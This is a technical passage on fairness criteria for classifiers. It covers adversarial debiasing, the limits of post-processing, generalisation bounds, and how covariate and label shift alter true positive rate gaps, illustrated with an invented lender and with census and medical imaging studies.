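Adversarial training works directly from the definition of equalised odds, under which the prediction reveals nothing about A to someone who already knows Y. The lender therefore trains a second model, called the adversary, to guess each person's group from the prediction and the label. It trains the main model to predict repayment well and to make the adversary's guesses poor:

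minimise (prediction loss − α × adversary's loss),

where α sets how much the second aim counts. The software alternates between improving the adversary and improving the main model. For equal opportunity, the adversary sees only people who repaid.

In the invented lender's data, 720 of the 1,020 accepted repayers belong to group a, and 200 of the 280 refused repayers belong to group b. An adversary that guesses "a" for accepted repayers and "b" for refused ones is right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for always guessing "a". If the lender raises group b's true positive rate to 90%, the decision no longer helps the adversary, and its accuracy falls to 62%.

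Developers normally train the adversary with a loss based on probabilities, because accuracy can miss a gap in true positive rates. If the rates are 90% for group a and 85% for the other group, "a" is still the better guess for both accepted and refused repayers, so the adversary is right 62% of the time, as it would be with no gap. An adversary that outputs probabilities can detect the gap, because the chance that a repayer belongs to group a is 63% after an acceptance and 52% after a refusal.

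The approach suits neural networks, which are already trained by gradient descent, and it extends easily to scores and to many groups. But its weight α doesn't correspond to any particular gap in true positive rates, so the lender has to find a suitable value by trial and error. An adversary may also fail because it is too simple or poorly trained, in which case its failure isn't evidence that the main model meets the criterion. As with the covariance, the lender still has to measure the true positive rates directly.

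### Where post-processing falls short

All these methods take more work than adjusting a finished model, but they can avoid using group membership at decision time. In principle, they can also be more accurate, and Woodworth and colleagues constructed an example where the difference in accuracy is as large as it could be.

Suppose half of all applicants repay, including 95% of group 1 and 5% of group 0, so group membership alone predicts repayment correctly for 95% of people. The lender also has a single yes/no record X, which predicts repayment correctly for 90% of people and is unrelated to group among repayers and among defaulters. When group and X give different predictions, group is more likely to be right, so the most accurate yes/no classifier ignores X and accepts exactly the members of group 1. Its error rate is 5%, and its true positive rate is 100% for group 1 and 0% for group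 0.

Post-processing can't repair this classifier. Post-processing uses only the prediction and the group, which are now the same thing, so it must treat all members of a group alike. To equalise the rates, it has to give everyone the same chance of a loan, which results in an error rate of 50%. A lender that considered the criterion during training could have used X alone, which satisfies equalised odds with an error rate of 10%.

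This is consistent with Hardt and colleagues' theorem that post-processing a perfect score is optimal. The full score would give the four kinds of applicant repayment probabilities of 99%, 68%, 32% and 1%, and a lender could recover X from it with a high cutoff for group 1 and a low one for group 0. The yes/no classifier discarded that information. Woodworth and colleagues showed that a score can lose it too, because a linear model limited to few features also selects the group and drops X, after which post-processing again does no better than chance. They concluded that, in general, a lender must account for the criterion during training. The example supports the narrower advice that many lenders should post-process a detailed score rather than a bare decision or a score from a heavily restricted model.

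To get around their own hardness result, Woodworth and colleagues proposed a weaker criterion, which they call equalised correlations. It requires that a score R satisfy

cov(R, A) × var(Y) = cov(R, Y) × cov(Y, A).

The condition lets the score vary with group only as much as we would expect from the score's link to repayment and repayment's link to group. For a linear score, this is a single linear equation in the coefficients, so the fitting problem stays convex if the loss is convex. If features, group and label are jointly normal, the condition is equivalent to equalised odds for linear scores.

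A yes/no label is not normally distributed, and for such labels the weaker criterion can miss large gaps in error rates between groups. If we treat the lender's decision as the score, a gap in true positive rates can cancel an opposite gap in false positive rates. With the invented lender's numbers of repayers and defaulters, the equation is satisfied if group a has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%, while group b has rates of 80% and 41.5%. The relaxation also weakens the case for constrained training, because Woodworth and colleagues proved that, with squared loss, a lender can find the best linear score under this criterion by fitting an ordinary linear score and then correcting it.

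### Comparing the methods on real data

By 2023, hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested such claims in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Hardt had a stake in the result because he had co-written the 2016 paper that proposed post-processing, but he and Cruz published their code and the results for every model.

"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" identifies two flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers had usually required post-processing to equalise error rates across groups exactly but allowed other methods to leave a small gap, which reduces accuracy less. They had also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a new method could appear better only because its model predicted better.

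Cruz and Hardt handled the unequal gaps with a linear program that post-processes a score to any chosen tolerance. For the unequal models, they took each model trained under a fairness constraint and chose new group thresholds purely for accuracy. This step, which they call unprocessing, undoes the constraint and shows how good the underlying score is.

The main experiment used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, such as income and employment, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records and four racial groups. Cruz and Hardt combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods, including both versions of Agarwal and colleagues' method. This gave 20 combinations, counting the standard models on their own, and they trained 50 versions of each with different settings for each task. They repeated the five tasks with only Black and white people and added a survey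 of medical spending, for a total of 11,000 models.

For each task, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness. They post-processed that model to every tolerance from zero up to its original gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all 1,000 models on data that none of the models had used. In all 11 comparisons, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every gap, within the margin of error. Post-processing was also much faster: solving the linear program usually took a few seconds, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary model.

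Fairness methods may still be useful in training despite this result. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had come from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest such methods may benefit from the extra computing time they use. Some of the two-group comparisons were also easy tests, because on two tasks even the most accurate model had a gap below one point.

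Woodworth and colleagues' counterexample remains valid, but nothing like it appeared in these data. Cruz and Hardt's explanation is that boosted decision trees, which supplied the best model on every census task, produce nearly optimal scores from tables of this kind. They did not test image or text data, Zafar and colleagues' method, or adversarial training, and they measured equalised odds rather than equal opportunity alone. For an American lender, the more important limit is that the best-performing method sets thresholds by race. The study shows that constrained training would gain such a lender little accuracy if it could use group thresholds, but it doesn't show which method is best if it can't.

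Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, study image classification and aim to combine the accuracy of constrained training with the convenience of post-processing, which lets a lender change the permitted gap between groups without retraining. When a lender relaxes the criterion, its thresholds move back towards 50%, and every decision that changes raises expected accuracy. Accuracy therefore recovers fastest when many people score close to the thresholds set under the strictest criterion, because their decisions change first. Sakata and Fukuchi train the model's internal features to push scores towards those thresholds while still predicting well, and then set group thresholds as usual.

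They tested the method on two sets of face photographs (CelebA and UTKFace), census income data (Adult) and COMPAS. The table gives each method's hypervolume, which is the area of the accuracy–fairness plot that its results cover. Higher is better. The constrained-training column shows the better of two methods, both of which train a new model for every permitted gap.

| Data set | Ordinary post-processing | Constrained training | Sakata and Fukuchi |
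|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| UTKFace | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Adult | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

On CelebA, the new method took about 50 minutes to train, and adjusting it to ten different gaps then took 0.05 seconds. The faster constrained method took 37 minutes for each gap.

In Sakata and Fukuchi's experiments, constrained training beat ordinary post-processing on both sets of photographs, which Cruz and Hardt had not tested, and on COMPAS, which they had avoided because of errors in its data. The COMPAS difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Sakata and Fukuchi did not use unprocessing, so some of the differences may come from better underlying scores. Their theory covers equal opportunity, but they measured only demographic parity, so we don't yet know how much the method would help a lender that wants equal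 true positive rates. They left equalised odds for future work.

### From the training data to new applicants

All of these methods equalise rates in a sample, while the lender cares about people who have yet to apply. For a classifier that the lender chose without looking at the sample, a simple guarantee connects the two. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap among new applicants ≤ gap in the sample + √(2 ln(4/δ)/m),

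where m is the number of repayers in whichever group has fewer. Woodworth and colleagues proved a bound of this form for equalised odds, which depends on the rarest combination of group and label. The version for equal opportunity has a short proof.

The whole guarantee depends on the assumption that the repayers from group b in the sample are independent draws from the same distribution as future repayers from group b. Under this assumption, the classifier accepts each of them with probability equal to its true positive rate among new applicants from the group. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the share accepted among m such people differs from that rate by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2mt²). Setting this bound to δ/2 gives t = √(ln(4/δ)/(2m)). The same argument applies to group a, where the sample is at least as large. With probability at least 1 −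 δ, both measured rates are therefore within t of their true values, so the measured gap between them is within 2t of the true gap. This 2t is the last term in the guarantee.

With 500 repayers in the smaller group and δ = 5%, that term is 13 percentage points. With 5,000 repayers it is about 4, and getting it below 2 requires about 22,000. The total number of applicants doesn't appear in the formula, so a million extra records from group a would not improve the guarantee if group b stayed the same size. These margins are wider than the earlier confidence interval for the same lender's gap because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case.

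Training violates the condition that the lender chose its classifier without looking at the sample. A lender that searches through many classifiers for one with a small gap tends to find one whose gap is small partly by luck. If it chooses among K classifiers, the guarantee still holds with ln(4K/δ) in place of ln(4/δ). For a million classifiers and 500 repayers, the margin doubles to 27 points. Families with adjustable coefficients contain infinitely many classifiers, so a measure of the family's flexibility replaces ln K. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee also weakens as the family becomes more flexible. Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case in which the gap on new data grows with the number of classifiers in the family, which shows that the effect can be real and not just the result of a loose bound.

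They therefore proposed training in two steps. The lender splits its data in half. On one half, it finds the most accurate classifier whose gaps are within a small tolerance. On the other half, it post-processes that classifier to reduce the remaining gaps. The correction involves only four acceptance probabilities, so it has little room to fit chance patterns in the data, and the guarantee for the final gap no longer depends on how flexible the original family was. The correction also adds little error. If the larger of the classifier's two gaps is three points, removing both adds at most three points to the error rate. However, the lender again needs to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

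The training step, as described, is too slow to run for almost any useful family of classifiers. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, used Agarwal and colleagues' method for it instead. They also adapted both steps to data in which people report their group through a randomising device that sometimes gives the wrong answer, so nobody can be sure of any individual's group. Suppose the device gives the right answer 75% of the time. Among the invented lender's repayers, the true positive rates by reported group would be 85% and 70%, and the gap would look like 14 points when it is really 30. Because the lender knows how often the device is wrong, it can use Mozannar and colleagues' correction to estimate the true rates from the reported ones, but the corrected estimates are less precise and so require more data.

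## Why the guarantee needs an unchanged covariate distribution

The finite-sample guarantee for constrained training assumes that a group's future repayers come from the same distribution as those in the training data. Post-processing relies on the same assumption, as Rezaei, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020). Their example was lending, where the economy and the kind of person who applies both change. Collecting more records from the old population doesn't help, because they only describe that population more precisely.

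Covariate shift can stop a classifier from accepting the same share of repayers in every group, even though only the mix of applicants changes and a model that estimated repayment correctly still does.

### How the mix of applicants affects the rate

Suppose the classifier accepts a member of group a with record x with probability h(x, a), which is 0 or 1 unless the rule involves chance. Let r(x, a) be that person's probability of repaying, P(Y = 1 | x, a), and let p(x | a) be the share of group a that has record x. The group's true positive rate is the average of h over its repayers. By Bayes' rule, the share of those repayers who have record x is proportional to r(x, a)p(x | a), so

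TPRₐ = Σ h(x, a) r(x, a) p(x | a) / Σ r(x, a) p(x | a),

where both sums run over all possible records. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, wrote the rate in an equivalent form and observed that under covariate shift only p(x | a) can vary. The lender's rule fixes h, and r stays the same by definition. But p determines how much each kind of record counts in the average.

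To find the size of the change, let w(x) be the density ratio within the group, which is the target population's p(x | a) divided by the source population's. Multiplying p by w in both sums gives the true positive rate in the target population. If we then divide both sums by the source base rate, they become averages over the group's repayers in the source population:

target TPR = E(hw | Y = 1, a) / E(w | Y = 1, a).

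The source rate is E(h | Y = 1, a). Subtracting it gives

target TPR − source TPR = Cov(h, w | Y = 1, a) / E(w | Y = 1, a).

The covariance is positive, and the true positive rate rises, if the classifier tends to accept the repayers whose records are becoming more common; if it tends to refuse them, the covariance is negative and the rate falls. The denominator is the group's new base rate divided by its old one, so for a given covariance the true positive rate changes more when the base rate falls. Replacing Y = 1 with Y = 0 gives the change in the false positive rate. Chen and colleagues proved a simpler version for acceptance rates, in which the change equals the covariance of h and w over the whole group.

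These formulas work only if every record in the target population also occurs in the source population. If a lender starts receiving applications from people unlike any it has seen, w has no finite value for them, and the old data contain no evidence about how often they repay.

### An example with two bands

Suppose the only feature is whether an applicant's income is high or low. In both groups, high-income applicants repay with probability 0.8 and low-income applicants with probability 0.2. The lender accepts every high-income applicant and no low-income applicants. At first, half of each group has a high income. Then the high-income share of group 1 falls to one fifth, while group 0 stays the same.

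| Per 1,000 applicants | Group 0, and group 1 before the shift | Group 1 after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| High band (accepted): would repay, would default | 400, 100 | 160, 40 |
| Low band (refused): would repay, would default | 100, 400 | 160, 640 |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 400/500 = 80% | 160/320 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 5.9% |

The classifier satisfied equalised odds before the shift. Afterwards it has an equal opportunity gap of 30 percentage points, although the rule and the probability of repaying given a person's band have not changed.

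The covariance formula gives the same answer. The density ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in the high band and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in the low band. Of group 1's original repayers, 80% were in the high band, so E(w | Y = 1) is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64. The covariance is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.64 = −0.192, and dividing it by 0.64 gives −0.3.

If a share s of the group is in the high band, the true positive rate is 4s/(1 + 3s). A fall in s from 50% to 40% lowers the rate by 7 points, but a fall from 20% to 10% lowers it by 19. The same change in the mix therefore lowers the rate more in a group with few strong records.

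The model's estimates for group 1 are exactly as good as before, though the lender could easily misread the group's drop in AUC from 0.80 to 0.72 as a sign that they have become worse. The AUC drops because the groups now differ in their mix of risks, an example of the infra-marginality that Corbett-Davies and Goel described. Even so, half of the creditworthy people in group 1 now fail to get a loan, compared with a fifth before.

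Rezaei and colleagues saw such gaps emerge in a set of German credit records. They used Hardt and colleagues' post-processing to equalize a classifier's true positive rates for men and women in a source sample. Then they measured the gap between those rates in target samples that they had made increasingly different from the source. The gap generally widened as the difference grew, both with post-processing and with a method that enforced the criterion during training.

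### When both groups shift in the same way

If the share of people in the high band had fallen to one fifth in both groups in the example, both true positive rates would have dropped to 50% and stayed equal. But this depends on income predicting repayment equally well in both groups.

Suppose instead that in group 1 income does not predict repayment, but a record of paying rent on time does. Half of group 1 has a good rent record and repays with probability 0.8, and the other half repays with probability 0.2. Rent records are unrelated to income. The lender accepts people with high incomes in group 0 and people with good rent records in group 1, so both true positive rates are 80%. A recession then reduces the share of people with high incomes from a half to a fifth in both groups, but does not change rent records. The density ratio is the same function of income in both groups. In group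 0 it is lower for the people the lender accepts, so the true positive rate falls to 50%. In group 1 it is unrelated to acceptance, so the rate stays at 80%.

A rule that ignores group membership can also fail. Suppose each group has 100 people with strong records, 100 with middling records and 100 with weak records, and the lender accepts only those with strong records. The table gives the probability of repaying.

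| | Strong | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Group 1 | 80% | 25% | 25% |

In each group, 130 people would repay and the lender accepts 80 of them, a true positive rate of 62%. Suppose that next year each group has 180 people with middling records and 20 with weak ones. Group 0 then has 154 repayers, of whom the lender still accepts 80, so its true positive rate falls to 52%. Group 1 still has 130 repayers and a true positive rate of 62%, because its members with middling and weak records are equally likely to repay.

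The lender accepts 100 of 300 applicants in each group both before and after this shift, and the share of its borrowers who repay does not change. The ten-point gap comes entirely from applicants it rejected.

### When base rates change

By contrast, label shift within groups, where only the balance between repayers and defaulters changes, leaves the true and false positive rates unchanged. Suppose group 1's base rate falls from 50% to 20% in the two-band example. Of every 1,000 applicants, 200 would now repay, and 80% of those, the same share as before, are in the high band, which is 160 people. Of the 800 who would default, 20%, or 160, are in the high band. The true and false positive rates are therefore still 80% and 20%.

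Asiaee and Aryan proved the general result in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026). If P(X | Y, A) is the same in the source and target populations, then any fixed rule that applies thresholds to a score has the same true and false positive rates in each group, however the groups' base rates change. A classifier that met equal opportunity or equalised odds in the source population therefore still meets it in the target population. This follows because the score is a function of the record and the group. If the records of group 1's repayers have the same distribution as before, so do their scores, and the same share of those scores is above any threshold. The same reasoning applies to each group's non-repayers, so each group's ROC curve is unchanged. Chen and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that label shift leaves both criteria intact, and the 2026 paper adds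 an account of which other criteria fail.

Demographic parity is one of those. By the same arithmetic as in McNamara's formula, a group's acceptance rate changes by TPR − FPR for each unit of change in its base rate. In the example, the lender used to accept 50% of both groups. It now accepts 32% of group 1, so parity fails by 18 points, which is 0.6 times the fall of 30 points in the base rate. Asiaee and Aryan showed that parity can survive a change in base rates from π₀ and π₁ to π₀′ and π₁′ only if

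(π₀′ − π₀)(TPR₀ − FPR₀) = (π₁′ − π₁)(TPR₁ − FPR₁).

If TPR − FPR is the same in both groups, this means that both base rates must change by the same number of percentage points. If TPR − FPR is half as large in group 1 as in the other group, group 1's base rate must change by twice as much. Few real changes would meet this condition. It also holds when TPR = FPR in both groups, but then the classifier is useless.

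They also simulated two groups whose base rates varied between 10% and 70%. The sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates stayed close to 0.03, while the gap in acceptance rates ranged from nearly zero to more than 0.2. Because they held P(X | Y, A) fixed, the simulation confirms the algebra but is no evidence that P(X | Y, A) stays fixed when real populations change.

The theorem also applies only while the lender keeps the same rule, and label shift gives the lender a strong reason to change it. In the example, people in group 1's high band now repay only half the time (160 of 320), below the 67% break-even point used earlier. A lender that updated its estimates would stop lending to group 1, and the group's true positive rate would fall to zero. Under covariate shift, the high band still repays 80% of the time, so the lender has no such reason to change its rule, but the unchanged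 rule violates the criterion.

Equal opportunity requires a weaker assumption than the theorem makes, because it concerns only repayers. Suppose 60% of group 1's original 500 repayers, chosen at random, lose their jobs in a recession and all default. The 200 who still repay are a random sample of the original repayers, so 80% of them are in the high band and the true positive rate stays at 80%. The 300 who lost their jobs now count as defaulters, and most of them had high-band incomes on record when they applied. This raises the false positive rate from 20% to 42.5%, so the classifier still satisfies equal opportunity but no longer satisfies equalised odds.

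### When only group sizes change

Changing only the sizes of the groups affects neither rate. An, Ding and colleagues proved this for equalised odds in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022). If ten times as many people from group 1 apply, with the same mix of records and the same chances of repaying, the numerator and denominator of each rate grow tenfold. The lender's overall profit and error rate can still change, because they are averages across groups.

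| Change in group 1 | True positive rate | False positive rate | Acceptance rate | Repayment rate in the high band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Ten times as many applicants | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Covariate shift: one fifth in the high band | 50% | 5.9% | 20% | 80% |
| Label shift: base rate of 20% | 80% | 20% | 32% | 50% |

In practice, a group's size rarely changes without its covariate distribution changing too. A lender that advertises to women will probably attract women who differ in age or income from those who applied before. The classifier may then violate equality of opportunity because the applicants' records have changed, not because there are more women.

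### When covariate shift does no harm

By the covariance formula, covariate shift leaves a group's true positive rate unchanged exactly when acceptance and the density ratio are uncorrelated among the group's repayers in the source population. That happens in several situations:

- The mix of records within the group stays the same, so that w = 1 for everyone.
- The features that shift are unrelated, among the group's repayers, to the features that determine the decision. Income in group 1 met this condition when the lender judged that group by rent records.
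- The classifier gives everyone in the group the same chance of acceptance, whatever their record.
- The classifier accepts everyone who has any chance of repaying, as a perfect predictor does.

Equal opportunity also survives if the shift moves every group's rate by the same amount, as when two identical groups change in identical ways.

A nearly perfect predictor keeps the true positive rate nearly stable only under moderate shifts. If the probabilities of repaying were 99% in the high band and 1% in the low band, group 1's true positive rate would fall from 99% to 96% when the share of the group in the high band fell to one fifth. If that share fell to 1%, the rate would be 50%.

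*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition that also covers other kinds of shift. A classifier that satisfies equal opportunity in one population also satisfies it in another if the features it uses have the same distribution among each group's Y = 1 members in both populations. For equalised odds, the same must also hold among each group's Y = 0 members. For demographic parity, the features must have the same distribution in each group as a whole. In one example, a model predicts flu from body temperature, exposure to the virus and age group, and clinics differ in how well they measure temperature and in how many children they see. A classifier that uses only exposure and age group meets the condition.

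But if the classifier uses every feature, this condition permits almost no covariate shift. Suppose everyone has some chance of repaying, and this chance stays the same for each record. Then the distribution of records among repayers can stay the same only if the distribution across the whole group does too. Singh and colleagues' condition is therefore useful mainly when the lender can leave out the features that shift, which may make the classifier less accurate.

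Making the classifier fair within every category of applicant does not always protect against a shift. An and colleagues proved that it does for a shift in a background factor, such as the equipment a hospital uses, if the classifier satisfies equalised odds at every value of that factor. But their proof assumes that the factor is independent of group and label. The two-band classifier meets the equalised-odds requirement, since it accepts every repayer in the high band and none in the low band, whichever group they belong to. A 30-point gap still opens, because the share of repayers who fall in each band comes to differ between the groups.

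Real shifts can violate all of these conditions at once. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They compared the American patients whose data had trained it with patients in Colombia. The Colombian patients were older. Some conditions were more or less common even among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even for the same condition, age and sex. None of the independence conditions for keeping a fairness measure constant held. (Schrouff and colleagues use "covariate shift" for a change in how the features arise from their causes, such as a new camera. Such a change can alter P(Y | X, A), so it need not be covariate shift in the sense used here.)

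### Why new applicants' records are not enough

A lender has the records of new applicants as soon as they apply, but finds out who repays only months or years later. It can therefore immediately measure how p(x | a) has changed, but it can't measure a true positive rate because it doesn't yet know who will repay.

Suppose the lender notices that 32% of group 1's new applicants are in the high band, down from 50%. Either covariate shift or label shift could produce this drop.

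| Per 1,000 applicants in group 1 | If covariate shift | If label shift |
|---|---|---|
| High band (accepted): would repay, would default | 256, 64 | 160, 160 |
| Low band (refused): would repay, would default | 136, 544 | 40, 640 |
| True positive rate | 65% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity gap with group 0 | 15 points | 0 |
| Share of correct decisions | 80% | 80% |

The applicants' records are identical in the two columns, so no calculation from those records can determine which column is right. In this example, knowing the classifier's accuracy would not help either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that unlabeled data identify the distribution of features in the target population, but not the distribution of features among people with a given label. A million more applications would give the lender a more precise figure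 for the high band, but no information about which of those applicants will repay.

A lender that knew it faced covariate shift could calculate the 65% by combining the new records with the old repayment probabilities. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves the corresponding result for accuracy, that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target population can be estimated only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the labelled source data and the target features, determine P(Y | X) in that population. No method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

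The new records can't provide evidence for the assumption. Singh and colleagues noted that their conditions can't be tested without labelled target data, except the condition for demographic parity, which doesn't involve labels. The lender therefore has to rely on what it knows about why its applicants changed. An advertising campaign that attracts people with lower incomes suggests covariate shift, while widespread redundancies suggest that the repayment probabilities have changed too.

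A lender eventually gets labels for the loans it makes. These would distinguish the two columns in the table, since 80% of its borrowers in group 1 would repay under covariate shift and 50% under label shift. But the lender gets no labels for the people it refused, so it can't rule out changes among them. If the high band still repaid 80% of the time but repayment in the low band fell from 20% to 5%, the lender's loan book would look the same as under covariate shift, but the true positive rate would be 88% instead of 65%.

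To measure the rate directly, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of applicants, including people it would normally refuse. Small samples give poor estimates. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) reports estimates of the gap in true positive rates from repeated random samples of 50, 100 and 200 labelled cases in four data sets. The variance of these estimates shrank only slowly as the samples grew. In the original two-band example, where the true gap is 30 points, a sample of 100 applicants from each group would contain about 50 repayers from group 0 and 32 from group 1, giving a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Sampling 400 from each group would reduce the margin to about 10 points, but the sample would include about 520 people in the low band, about 416 of whom would default.

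## What happened when classifiers met new populations

Because lenders rarely learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, most measurements of the gap between groups' error rates in a new population come from census surveys and hospital archives, which record an outcome for everyone. Researchers train a classifier on one part of the data, apply it unchanged to another, and compare the gap in both. The gap usually changed, though it did not always widen, and covariate shift was rarely the only cause.

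### From one state to another

For years, researchers tested fairness methods mainly on UCI Adult, a data set of 48,842 records from a 1994 American survey. It has appeared in more than 300 papers on the subject, but data from a single survey can't show how a classifier performs on new populations. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues built new data sets from the American Community Survey, covering every state in each year from 2014 to 2018. Cruz and Hardt later used the same survey to compare fairness methods.

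The main task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from ten features, including age, sex and race. Ding and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on one state's 2018 records. They then used Hardt and colleagues' post-processing to equalise true positive rates across racial groups, and tested the classifier on data from the other 49 states.

The gap in true positive rates between groups varied widely from state to state, and the gap in the state where a classifier was trained did not predict the gap elsewhere. Without post-processing, the gap in other states could be wider or narrower than in the training state. With post-processing, a classifier that had equal rates in the training state could have clearly unequal rates in other states.

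Some of this variation is sampling noise, because the survey reaches very few members of some groups in some states. If a state's test data include 50 Black people who earn more than $50,000, the estimate of their true positive rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The move between states probably involved more than one kind of shift. States differ in their mix of ages and occupations, which alone would be covariate shift. But wages also differ, so two people with the same record can have different chances of earning more than $50,000 in different states. Ding and colleagues did not try to separate these causes.

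Training a separate classifier in each state and adjusting it for demographic parity raised accuracy to 80.2%, from 79.2% with one national classifier, and kept the national gap in acceptance rates below one percentage point. A lender can do this only where it already has labelled data.

A different view of what goes wrong comes from Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, who call changes in the groups' shares of the population "the primary driver of deployment bias in practice". Let π be group b's share of all the people with Y = 1. The true positive rate for the whole population is then

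overall TPR = (1 − π)TPRₐ + πTPR_b.

For the invented lender, with rates of 90% and 60%, the overall rate falls from 90% to 60% as π rises from 0 to 1. This 30-point fall is the equal opportunity gap, so a classifier satisfies equal opportunity if its overall rate is the same whatever the groups' shares. Changing only the groups' sizes doesn't change the gap, so the gaps that Ding and colleagues saw in census data from other states must have come from differences within the groups, or from noise.

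### From one year to the next

Using a classifier in a later year made much less difference than using it in a different place. Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year's data up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the equal opportunity gap stayed essentially constant for models with and without a fairness correction.

Ding and colleagues found this surprising and left the explanation open. The reason may be that the mix of people in a whole country changes slowly. In the earlier example with two income bands, raising the share of high-income applicants from 50% to 52% in one group alone would open a gap of just over one point. Wage growth also raised incomes in every group at once. The test covers four years of steady economic growth, so it is weak evidence about what a recession would do.

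Even when a gap is stable, training on newer data may not narrow it. Ding and colleagues compared a model trained on the 1994 survey with one trained on 1.6 million records from 2018, and the newer model had the wider gap.

| Training data | True positive rate, white people | True positive rate, Black people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 58.0% | 46.5% | 11.5 points |
| 2018 | 66.5% | 51.7% | 14.8 points |

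The comparison is imperfect because the label's meaning had changed. In 1994, 76% of all earners and 88% of Black earners made less than $50,000, but by 2018 an income that high was much more common.

### From one hospital to another

In the study of skin photographs mentioned earlier, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 cases from American clinics. The model chooses among 27 categories, so they compared accuracy instead of true positive rates, and counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. Accuracy was nearly equal across age groups, with a largest gap of 1.05 percentage points, so the model needed no fairness correction. Among 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap between age groups was 12.86 points.

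To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues first drew a causal diagram. In it, age and sex influence which condition a patient has, and all three influence the photograph. They then tested whether each variable still differed between the countries after making its causes comparable. For instance, they weighted the patients so that both countries had the same mix of ages and sexes, then compared how common each condition was.

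The tests showed changes in all three parts of the data, which Schrouff and colleagues call a compound shift. The median age was 40 in the American data and 44 in the Colombian, and three of the 27 categories differed significantly in frequency even after the weighting. For one common diagnosis in older women, the median case had three photographs in the United States and five in Colombia, although these figures come from only 61 and 18 cases.

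In their other study, Schrouff and colleagues did apply a fairness correction, post-processing a classifier's predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups. The classifier used intensive care records from a Boston hospital to predict, from a patient's first 24 hours, whether the stay would exceed three days. They trained it on 17,641 patients in general units and tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units.

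| Difference between age groups | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds gap, no correction | about 5 points | 5 points |
| Equalised odds gap, corrected | 0.001 points | 16 points |
| Accuracy gap, no correction | about 7 points | about 7 points |
| Accuracy gap, corrected | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |

The correction almost eliminated the gap in the general units but tripled it in the cardiac units. A likely reason is that the original model was relatively inaccurate for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively accurate for them in the cardiac units. An adjustment that compensated for the pattern in the general units could therefore make the opposite pattern worse.

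Schrouff and colleagues classify this shift as compound too. Cardiac patients were older and more often male, and they had different earlier illnesses and treatments. But once the researchers made those factors comparable, they found no significant difference in laboratory results or in the chance of a long stay. This is roughly what covariate shift would look like, since the mix of patients changed and the outcome for a given record apparently did not. The evidence is limited because the tests compared only averages and the records omit the reason for admission. Two patients with identical records may be in intensive care for different reasons and have different chances of a long stay.

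### Chest X-rays from five other collections

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of whether models that are fairer on the population they were trained on are also fairer on new ones. They trained 3,456 models on 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston to identify an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no abnormality. They then tested the models on five other collections of X-rays, gathered in California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

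Yang and colleagues measured how often the models missed disease in each group. If Y = 1 means that a patient is ill and acceptance means that the model flags the patient for a doctor, a difference in this rate between groups is an equal opportunity gap. Ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. For enlarged hearts, the gap was about 20 points, and several training methods closed it on data from the same source as the training data, with little loss in AUC.

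For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute, the researchers then compared the models' gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. AUC transferred well in every combination, so a model that ranked patients better in Boston usually did so elsewhere. The gaps were much less consistent. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation across models between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

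Yang and colleagues also followed individual models, including one trained in California to recognise X-rays with no abnormality. In California, it wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 points. In Boston, the difference was 3.2 points because the error rate had risen by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women.

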